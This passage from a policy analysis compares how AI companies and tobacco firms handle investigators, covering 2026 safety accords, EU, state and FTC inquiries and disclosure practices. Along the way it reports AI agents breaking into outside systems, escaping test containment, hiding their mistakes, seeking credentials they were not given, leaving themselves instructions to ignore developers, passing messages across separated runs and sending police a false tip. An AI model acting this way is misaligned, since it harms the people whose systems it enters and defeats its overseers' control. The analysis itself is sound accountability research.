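| Main task | Pay for research into smoking and health | A scientific director hired by the industry | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking | An internal team at each company |
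| Outside experts | Invite disinterested scientists to advise on research | Nobody | Have an outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls | A committee of the company's board |
| Acting on bad results | None | Nobody | Fix the problems found | The internal team and the board committee |
| Joint work | Set up a shared research committee | The companies themselves | Meet regularly to update safety standards | The companies themselves |
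| Government | Cooperate with those who protect public health | Nobody | Accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law | Congress, if it acts |

The AI companies' 2026 promises go further in substance than the cigarette makers' did. The cigarette makers denied that their product was harmful and offered to study the question, while the AI companies named specific dangers and promised to control and repair their own products. Neither group promised to publish what its experts found.

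The promised audits will judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company with weak controls can therefore pass if they work as it intended. The accord also lets each company choose its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

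In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, each is to have the minimum internal standards that the auditors would apply, and to aim for a first meeting of its board committee. The deadlines are voluntary too, and the companies have set none for finishing an audit.

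Some of the same companies made a second promise on 9 November 2026, when six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents. Microsoft signed only the Paris document, while Google and Meta signed only the Washington one.

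### A delaying move or a first step

The companies signed the accord when it had become easier to demand a law, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked systems and amid public anger about data centres. Its chief drafter had distanced his company from calls to slow AI development. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that the companies already took some of the steps or had promised to, so much of the accord required little of them. In the same report, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

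Internal controls may also fail when they conflict with a launch date. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before one of those hacking incidents. The kind of team the accord requires would help only if its concerns could stop a release.

One reason to see the accord as a first step is that the companies accept in its text that the measures may become law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". OpenAI had also made some sacrifice the day before the lunch by halting the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step",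 though he thinks it leaves questions open. He writes for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation.

Some signatories have also asked for binding rules. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. The accord's auditors will have the same problem. Asking for a law is not proof of good faith either, since a company that already pays for safety controls gains if its rivals have to pay too, and a weak federal law could replace stricter state ones.

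The preemption theory fits the accord imperfectly, because Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, so the companies did not need to offer much to avoid a federal law. They may have been trying to reassure customers, investors or state legislators, or they may have meant what they signed. The six companies may also have had different motives. A bill that made the same four steps compulsory would help to tell their motives apart, because a company that had already taken those steps would lose little by supporting it.

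## How AI companies have answered investigators so far

Courts eventually opened the archives of the cigarette makers and parts of Google's and Meta's, but nobody has yet opened an AI company's records in the same way. Most of the demands that regulators have sent to frontier AI companies date from the second half of 2026, and they went mainly to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The companies answer in confidence, so outsiders can see only the wording of some requests, the companies' public statements, and facts revealed by victims, researchers and unnamed sources.

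### The laws behind the requests

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission and its AI Office have been able to enforce those demands since 2 August 2026. A request must state its purpose and deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company is still responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. The Commission can also test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, or take the model off the EU market.

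The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this maximum applies to false or incomplete answers as well as to breaches of the Act's other rules. If the Commission could impose it twice, once for the breach and once for the answer, L and S in the withholding formula would be equal, and L > q(L + S) would reduce to q < ½. Hiding a decisive document would then pay only if the chance of being caught were below 50%, compared with about 91% under EU competition law, which caps fines for bad answers much lower. Nobody has tested how the Commission would combine the two fines, and few companies are fined the maximum.

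California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, and deception by a model only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most of the incidents in 2026 injured nobody and many happened during tests, so California may not have required the companies to report them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but does not take effect until January 2027.

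On 9 October 2026, ten days after the voluntary accord with six companies, the White House made its own demand through the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force on AI. The task force told every AI company to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Its leaders called the process "not optional" in a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The leaders cited no statute and did not explain how the government would punish a company that failed to disclose an incident. A company that ignored the order would presumably risk other trouble, since the chair of the FTC is one of the task force's leaders.

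### Who revealed the 2026 incidents

Most of the requests concern AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems and said it did not know which model was responsible. About a week later OpenAI said the agent had been running on its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities and had reduced their safeguards for the tests.

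On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The company had not noticed at the time, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, dates the breaches to between April and July. More incidents followed, and the table lists the main ones in the order they became public.

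| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Not for about a week, according to Reuters' sources | Hugging Face in mid-July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | April to July | By late July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic model takes unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute tests it | Not public | Not public | The institute, 4 August |
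| OpenAI agents use a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board | Not public | Weeks before it confirmed the incident, according to a press report | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a public library of software | May | Not public | Outside researchers, 11 September |
| Six cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI models | From October 2025 | Not public | OpenAI, 16 September |
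| OpenAI agents breach an Australian government website and post 53 users' images online | Not public | Not public | OpenAI, researchers and the press, around 24 and 25 September |
| Anthropic model submits visa applications to the US State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | A State Department official, through Axios, 9 October |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | Not public | Not public | The police and Anthropic, by 9 October |

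Several delays were long, but the table doesn't always show whether a company was slow to discover an incident or slow to report it. Anthropic's model filed the first visa application in May, and the government heard about it in October. By the government's account, though, Anthropic discovered these incidents only in late September, so a decision to wait could explain at most about two and a half weeks of the five months. The State Department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic published its own report the same evening but, according to Curi and colleagues, gave no details about the government agencies involved.

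The case of the Graz wiki is more awkward for OpenAI. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the Commission "without undue delay". Cornelißen cites a report in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. OpenAI would have complied with the law if it had told the Commission promptly, even if it kept quiet in public.

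Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Commission about the July incidents before announcing them (Foo 2026, Reuters). The companies were more open than the cigarette makers or Facebook were with their research. But an early warning proves only that a company reported what it had found. Outside researchers brought the RubyGems attack to light four months after it happened. If OpenAI didn't know about that attack, it had nothing to report, and a company that monitors its agents badly will often miss such attacks.

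### From six incidents to tens of thousands

By 31 July, Reuters was reporting that OpenAI was looking into further cases of its agents escaping containment, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid their mistakes, looked for credentials nobody had given them, uploaded files to public websites, or exchanged messages between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

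Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating far more incidents, numbering in the tens of thousands. The sources said the total could still grow, though most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

The two figures count different things. OpenAI's six were types of misbehaviour that the company had investigated and written up, and one type alone covered 27 documents in which a model had left itself improper instructions. The larger figure covers any episode in which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts and tests in which researchers were trying to provoke bad behaviour.

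The number of tests also matters. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If a company carried out a million runs and its models misbehaved in 2% of them, it would have 20,000 incidents, even if all of them stayed inside the company. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where the task could not be solved any other way. That rate can't be applied to ordinary use, where a model usually has a legitimate way to finish the job.

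Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests. It notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases, and had connected the models to the internet by mistake while telling them that they were in a simulation. The scan's recall is unknown. Like the lawyers in the train accident study, Anthropic could count only the cases its search recognised.

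An investigator could not learn from any of these numbers how many outside organisations the companies' models entered without permission. The low figure left out cases still under review, and the high one counted laboratory exercises as well as real intrusions. A company could truthfully give either figure in answer to a loosely worded question.

OpenAI announced a procedure for future disclosures together with its six cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident for review by the company's safety teams, and employees whose managers overrule them can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. A slower track with no fixed deadline is mainly for complex cases that involve third parties. OpenAI has a good reason to wait in these cases, because publishing the details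 of a break-in before the victim has repaired its systems could help other attackers. But the cases with real victims, which matter most to regulators, may therefore take longest to come out.

### The European Commission's requests

Before its powers began in August 2026, the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to a new model. Anthropic, under pressure to do the same with its Claude Mythos model, turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as warning that the Commission would use its powers, once they began, to ensure any access it needed. By 10 September ENISA was testing models from both companies. The timing is consistent with the new powers having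 helped, although Anthropic may have been planning to grant access anyway.

The Commission first used those powers in the week of 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that it sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect a model from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (Euractiv) reports that the Commission sent copyright questions to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions.

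Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not name the recipients but said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request. The first formal requests may therefore have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the alarm, because they were already talking to officials. Informal talks can produce information faster, but the fines for misleading answers apply to formal requests.

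By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. The Commission has not explained what was missing. The companies may have left out damaging facts, or officials may not yet have asked precise enough questions.

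According to a later summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and how each company had changed its security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A company can answer most of these questions with a narrative its lawyers write for the purpose, which investigators value less than records employees made at the time.

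OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, and the Commission was still assessing the replies on 4 December, so they took about nine weeks at most. People familiar with the matter said formal investigations could begin in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Neither company has published its answers.

The Act exempts research, and the July incidents happened while the companies were testing models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption seems strongest when a model misbehaves inside a laboratory and weakest when it breaks into the computers of people who never agreed to take part in the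 research. If a court read the exemption broadly, developers would have a reason to classify as much of their testing as possible as research, much as the cigarette makers found reasons to put scientists under their lawyers.

### Subpoenas from the states

A coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about the safety of ChatGPT's users, days after the company filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering. OpenAI told reporters that it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). It also pointed to its protections for children, such as age prediction and parental controls. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the Associated Press asked a dozen attorneys general for details and got no response. Neither side has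 published the subpoena or described what OpenAI handed over.

Alabama, by contrast, published its demand online. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, dated 20 August, gave OpenAI 25 days to answer 16 requests about the break-in at Hugging Face and similar events. The state wanted all documents about the intrusion, everything showing when OpenAI learned of it, the names of all employees who had ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and the documents about those concerns. The employees' names and the documents about their concerns could lead investigators to a second source inside the company.

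The instructions also address several of the ways evidence disappeared in older cases. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must identify who destroyed it, when and why. It must list what it withholds as privileged and name the author and recipients. Someone at the company must swear that the search was complete and that nobody has concealed or altered anything, and could be charged with perjury for knowingly swearing falsely. But OpenAI could reasonably object to some requests as too broad. One covers all materials about any policy meant to ensure the safety of any evaluation of its models, which could include much of what its safety staff have written.

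The deadline was 14 September, and neither Alabama nor OpenAI has announced what happened. Two days after the deadline, OpenAI disclosed its six incidents. In one, a model left itself instructions to ignore its developers, which resembles something Alabama had specifically asked about, drawing on a July Reuters article. The sequence of a leak, a formal question and then an admission may be a sign that pressure worked. It doesn't prove that the subpoena caused the disclosure, because reporters and regulators had been investigating OpenAI on several fronts, and its staff had been reviewing incidents since the summer.

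On 14 October a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The states behind the June subpoena had not identified themselves, so it is unclear how far the two groups overlap. The lawsuit lets the states that sued obtain evidence through court discovery. Until then, OpenAI could negotiate with each office in private. Court filings may now make some of its internal documents public, as they did with Meta.

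Congress has been less forceful. In October 2025, two senior Republican senators wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and the chatbot company Character.AI. They asked about age checks, content restrictions and the reporting of safety incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025). A company can ignore such a letter without penalty unless the committee issues a subpoena.

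### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC began its investigation in the summer of 2026 and sent civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the day of the states' lawsuit. According to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026), the agency asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards.

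The FTC's request for marketing materials fits its powers. It can act against unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, but it has no general authority over dangerous research. Investigators can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its engineers were recording at the time, as plaintiffs did against the cigarette makers and Meta. The agency may find it easier to pursue the leak of users' images than the test in which a model attacked a stranger's computer, because the attack may be alarming without deceiving any customer.

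On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesman said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in probe*). The demands arrived on the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors. The company had already told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

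The complaint about scrutiny has some basis. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off users abroad from two of its models on national security grounds, and in October Anthropic was the only company publicly confirmed to face demands for testimony. But OpenAI received a document demand of about the same length on the same day, and Anthropic had just reported that its models had misused government systems. The FTC also plans to send demands to other organisations. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a leader of the White House task force, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell an ordinary consumer investigation from a political one.

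Neither company has said publicly what it has given the FTC, and the agency has declined to discuss the investigation. News reports on the EU, state and FTC inquiries up to 6 December 2026 mention no finding that either company obstructed them. This is only slightly reassuring because the inquiries are recent. The Justice Department says it took more than three years to learn that Google was deleting chats, so a similar problem at an AI company might not surface until 2029.

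### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The longest public dispute about an AI company's records comes from a private lawsuit. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. Other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT gave real users copied text.

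When a user deleted a conversation, OpenAI normally erased it within 30 days. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall were especially likely to delete the evidence. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect OpenAI's Enterprise customers. OpenAI called the order an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users, but the trial judge, Sidney Stein, left it in place. OpenAI no longer had to save new conversations after that September, but it had to keep those it had already saved.

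The two sides then argued over which conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. After the publishers accepted the smaller number, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and release only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It said that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

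By OpenAI's figure, the sample could contain up to 2,000 relevant conversations. If it contained 2,000, a random sample would estimate their true share to within about 4%, which is precise enough for a trial. But the estimate would also depend on how accurately the relevant conversations were identified. If OpenAI had run the search, it would have chosen the search terms, as Facebook did in 2019, and the publishers could not have checked what it missed. Wang also pointed out that conversations without any copied text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

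OpenAI's concern about privacy was still genuine. Its users weren't parties to the lawsuit, and a conversation about an illness or a divorce can identify someone even without a name. Sampling the conversations and removing names reduced that harm but did not eliminate it. The dispute also differed from the one over Google's chats, because OpenAI's deletion practice was known and the company argued about it openly before a judge. A company that cites its customers' privacy as a reason to withhold evidence from an opponent may be sincere. A court can test this by asking whether the company accepts safeguards that protect customers without letting it control the search.

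### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has also issued compulsory requests of its own. In 2025 it subpoenaed several non-profit groups that had criticised it, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who objected to its plans to become a more conventional company. One of the groups was Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home asking for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

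Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode. Encode said Musk was not funding it. It is fair to ask who funds a group that intervenes in a lawsuit, but the messages about a state bill are harder to connect to Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great". A jury threw out Musk's case in 2026.

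Courts can narrow an excessive subpoena, but a small group has to pay a lawyer to ask. The request for messages with former employees could also have a lasting effect on what investigators learn, because anyone thinking of telling an outside group about a safety problem now knows that the company may one day read the exchange. If fewer people speak up, the chance of discovering concealed evidence (q in the withholding formula) falls, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

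### What the companies volunteered

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed far more about their failures than the law clearly required. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the Hugging Face break-in, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. In late August it published a report conceding that it could have reacted sooner, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Anthropic also commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models, and it publishes rates of misbehaviour for each new model.

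Both companies also paused some training. Anthropic temporarily paused part of its AI training after the July incidents (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). On 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was conducting an in-depth analysis of its own incidents and the one in Britain. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Outsiders can't easily confirm how much training either company stopped, but a pause is expensive for a company racing its rivals.

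The companies may have had reasons besides candour to disclose all this. Both were preparing to sell shares, and a company that hides a known risk from investors invites lawsuits. Several victims could also have discovered the intrusions for themselves, as Hugging Face did, so keeping quiet would have been risky. These motives don't explain as well why the companies disclosed cases that stayed inside their own systems. OpenAI published that a model had invented missing data during training, which nobody outside the company was likely to notice. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Axios that the industry has no common standard for what to disclose and that OpenAI hoped to help create one.

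OpenAI still chose which cases to publish, and at least one of the six resembled behaviour that Reuters had already reported. Its announcement also came five days after outside researchers revealed the RubyGems attack, when further leaks must have looked likely. The review by METR and Redwood Research is a better check on OpenAI's selection, provided the reviewers can see the cases it left out and are free to publish what they find.

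## What the record predicts for AI companies

Until a court opens an AI company's archives, older cases can at least suggest how the company would behave if it responded to the same incentives. Several researchers have used the history of the tobacco industry to draw conclusions about how technology companies behave, with varying success.

### Who compares AI companies with cigarette makers

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares how cigarette makers and big technology companies fund university research. It argues that both industries began spending heavily after public opinion turned against them and legislation became more likely. The money bought a responsible image, influence over universities and what scientists chose to study, and a supply of friendly experts. Among computer science professors at four leading universities who had published on AI ethics and whose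 funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received money directly from a big technology company.

But among AI professors of every kind at the same universities, the figure was 48 of 83, also 58%. So the companies were not favouring the people who studied their ethics, as they might have to win over critics. Ordinary funding could still affect what researchers choose to study. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies intend to distort research, since only litigation revealed what the cigarette makers had intended.

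Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, are more concerned with calls for more evidence. An industry that faces regulation says the evidence of harm is too thin, but without regulation its companies don't have to produce any, so the evidence stays thin. They propose starting with laws that make companies produce evidence. They also ask readers to match three quotations to their sources, which include a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill.

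The quotations sound alike, but a sincere sceptic would use the same words. The cigarette makers were dishonest because they publicly doubted what their own research had found. Making the same accusation against an AI company would require evidence that its private findings contradict its public doubts.

One article that Casper and colleagues criticize calls for evidence-based AI policy but did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had industry ties. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, later wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) with Singer and colleagues. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. The report uses tobacco as a warning and also discusses oil companies. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts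 speculative. The report recommends that AI developers disclose what they know and that outsiders check it. It expressly does not suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies.

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) says the recommendations shaped SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

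*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety work can help a company avoid regulation, though it does not argue that the safety techniques fail. Companies present their tests as rigorous when they describe their own safety frameworks, but call the science of testing "nascent" when a legislature proposes binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that this immaturity was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". The two positions are compatible, because a company can revise an imperfect test more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. Anthropic's later support for SB 53, which requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves, is consistent with Amodei's reason.

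### The case against the comparison

Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" in readers who saw nothing wrong with industry money. A comparison chosen for that reason may persuade readers, but it is a poor way to predict behaviour. Nuclear power companies also sold a dangerous technology, yet they accepted inspectors from outside their own plants. Tobacco is the usual example partly because its archives are open and unusually damning.

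AI companies also differ from cigarette makers in a way that should matter to an investigator. They publish reports on the risks of their own models, including how often the models misbehave, while the cigarette makers told smokers that their products were not harmful.

Some AI companies ask for regulation, but this doesn't distinguish them much from firms in other industries. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Philip Morris similarly supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco, while its main rivals complained that the advertising limits would protect Philip Morris's market lead. Technology companies had also lobbied successfully to weaken SB 53 before it passed, according to Winshell's *California’s AI Safety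 Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025).

Staff at AI companies speak out far more readily than tobacco scientists did. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling advanced AI, resigned and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month journalists also revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms. SB 53 now protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

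AI systems also automatically record much of what they do. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for escapes, whereas Philip Morris had only the papers its employees had chosen to write and keep. But transcripts rarely show which managers knew what a model did or what they decided, and the cases against the cigarette makers and Meta relied heavily on what managers knew.

A planned share sale makes it riskier for a company to hide a known danger, because American investors can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The sale also gives the company a reason to postpone bad news until afterward. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds had shareholders throughout the decades they hid their research, so liability to investors did not make them candid.

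Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little sign that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with information. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study did not cover private meetings, where companies can also influence officials, and a company that wanted to withhold its best evidence would also cite little.

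These objections weaken any claim that AI executives are like tobacco executives, but they matter less to a prediction based on incentives. A company doesn't need a tobacco company's motives to see that deleted chats can't be used against it in court.

### Six predictions

| Prediction | What would refute it | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff move sensitive discussions to channels the company doesn't keep | Saved messages about safety are as frequent and frank after the first formal demands as before | Too early |
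| Companies put safety testing under their lawyers | Privilege logs list few tests or incident reviews | Too early |
| Companies publish good news about safety sooner and more fully than bad news | A complete list of tests shows that they publish bad results as often and as quickly as good ones | Supported for changes to safety policies; too early for test results |
| Companies mainly cite security or trade secrecy when they refuse an investigator | Their refusals mostly cite privilege, cost or users' privacy | Too early |
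| Voluntary pledges cluster just before binding action | Pledges are as common in quiet periods | Too early |
| Companies prepare for tests they know about | Models do as well on unfamiliar tests of the same ability | Supported for a commercial ranking; too early for safety tests |

### Unsaved chats and lawyers' files

Google employees turned off chat history to avoid creating evidence. AI companies, including Google, have since had ample warning against this from Google's court cases and regulators' revised preservation letters.

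A lack of saved messages about safety would not show that staff avoided leaving a record, because they may have had little to say. In Google's advertising case, plaintiffs found that the number of saved chats from two witnesses rose sharply after deletion stopped. At an AI company, an investigator could look for a fall in saved messages about safety after the summer of 2026. Discovery in the lawsuit that state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October may provide the first data.

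Cigarette makers sent scientific studies through their lawyers, and a judge found in 2025 that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit findings about teenagers. Lawyers already have a reason to be involved at AI companies. Gray and Noveroske, of the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, recommend having the general counsel review AI frameworks, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents, and checking that confidentiality agreements leave employees free to report incidents. Reviewing a finished report is ordinary compliance and would not make the test results behind it privileged.

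AI companies would struggle to claim privilege over routine tests, because courts protect documents whose main purpose is legal, and engineers use the test results to improve the next model. Companies are more likely to claim privilege over reviews of particular incidents. A company that expects a lawsuit has a legitimate reason to let its lawyers hire the investigators, and the findings may then count as work product. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced outside reviews of their 2026 incidents, which is slight evidence against this prediction.

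### What AI companies publish about safety

Drug companies published their successful antidepressant trials and left many of the failures in the FDA's files. The best evidence of a similar habit among AI companies comes from changes to their safety frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks, traced each commitment from one version to the next, and checked whether a reader of the company's own announcement or list of changes would have learned of each important change.

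Zhu counted 392 important changes across eight revisions that came with some account of what had changed. The companies' accounts omitted 30% of these changes and described another 34% only in general terms. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. In the accounts, 70% of those changes were not fully identified, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. If companies had reported the 187 weakenings as fully as the strengthenings, readers could have identified about 33 more of them.

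One example is Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An early version cited, for instance, a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace. A later version mentioned only acceleration beyond "historical rates", though the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Its announcement of that revision explained at length why it had loosened some commitments, but readers could not have fully identified 58 of the 86 changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

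Zhu does not infer an intention to hide anything. Employees who write a list of changes may be proudest of what they have added. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes, which is a weakness in his measurements. Language models made by Anthropic, one of the companies he studied, did much of the first classification and the checking. Their classifications often differed on whether an announcement had described a change fully or only in part, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% total. The difference between weakened and strengthened commitments remained when other models repeated part of the work.

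SB 53 now requires large developers to justify important changes within thirty days. Companies did not fully identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but there is no sign yet that it has helped.

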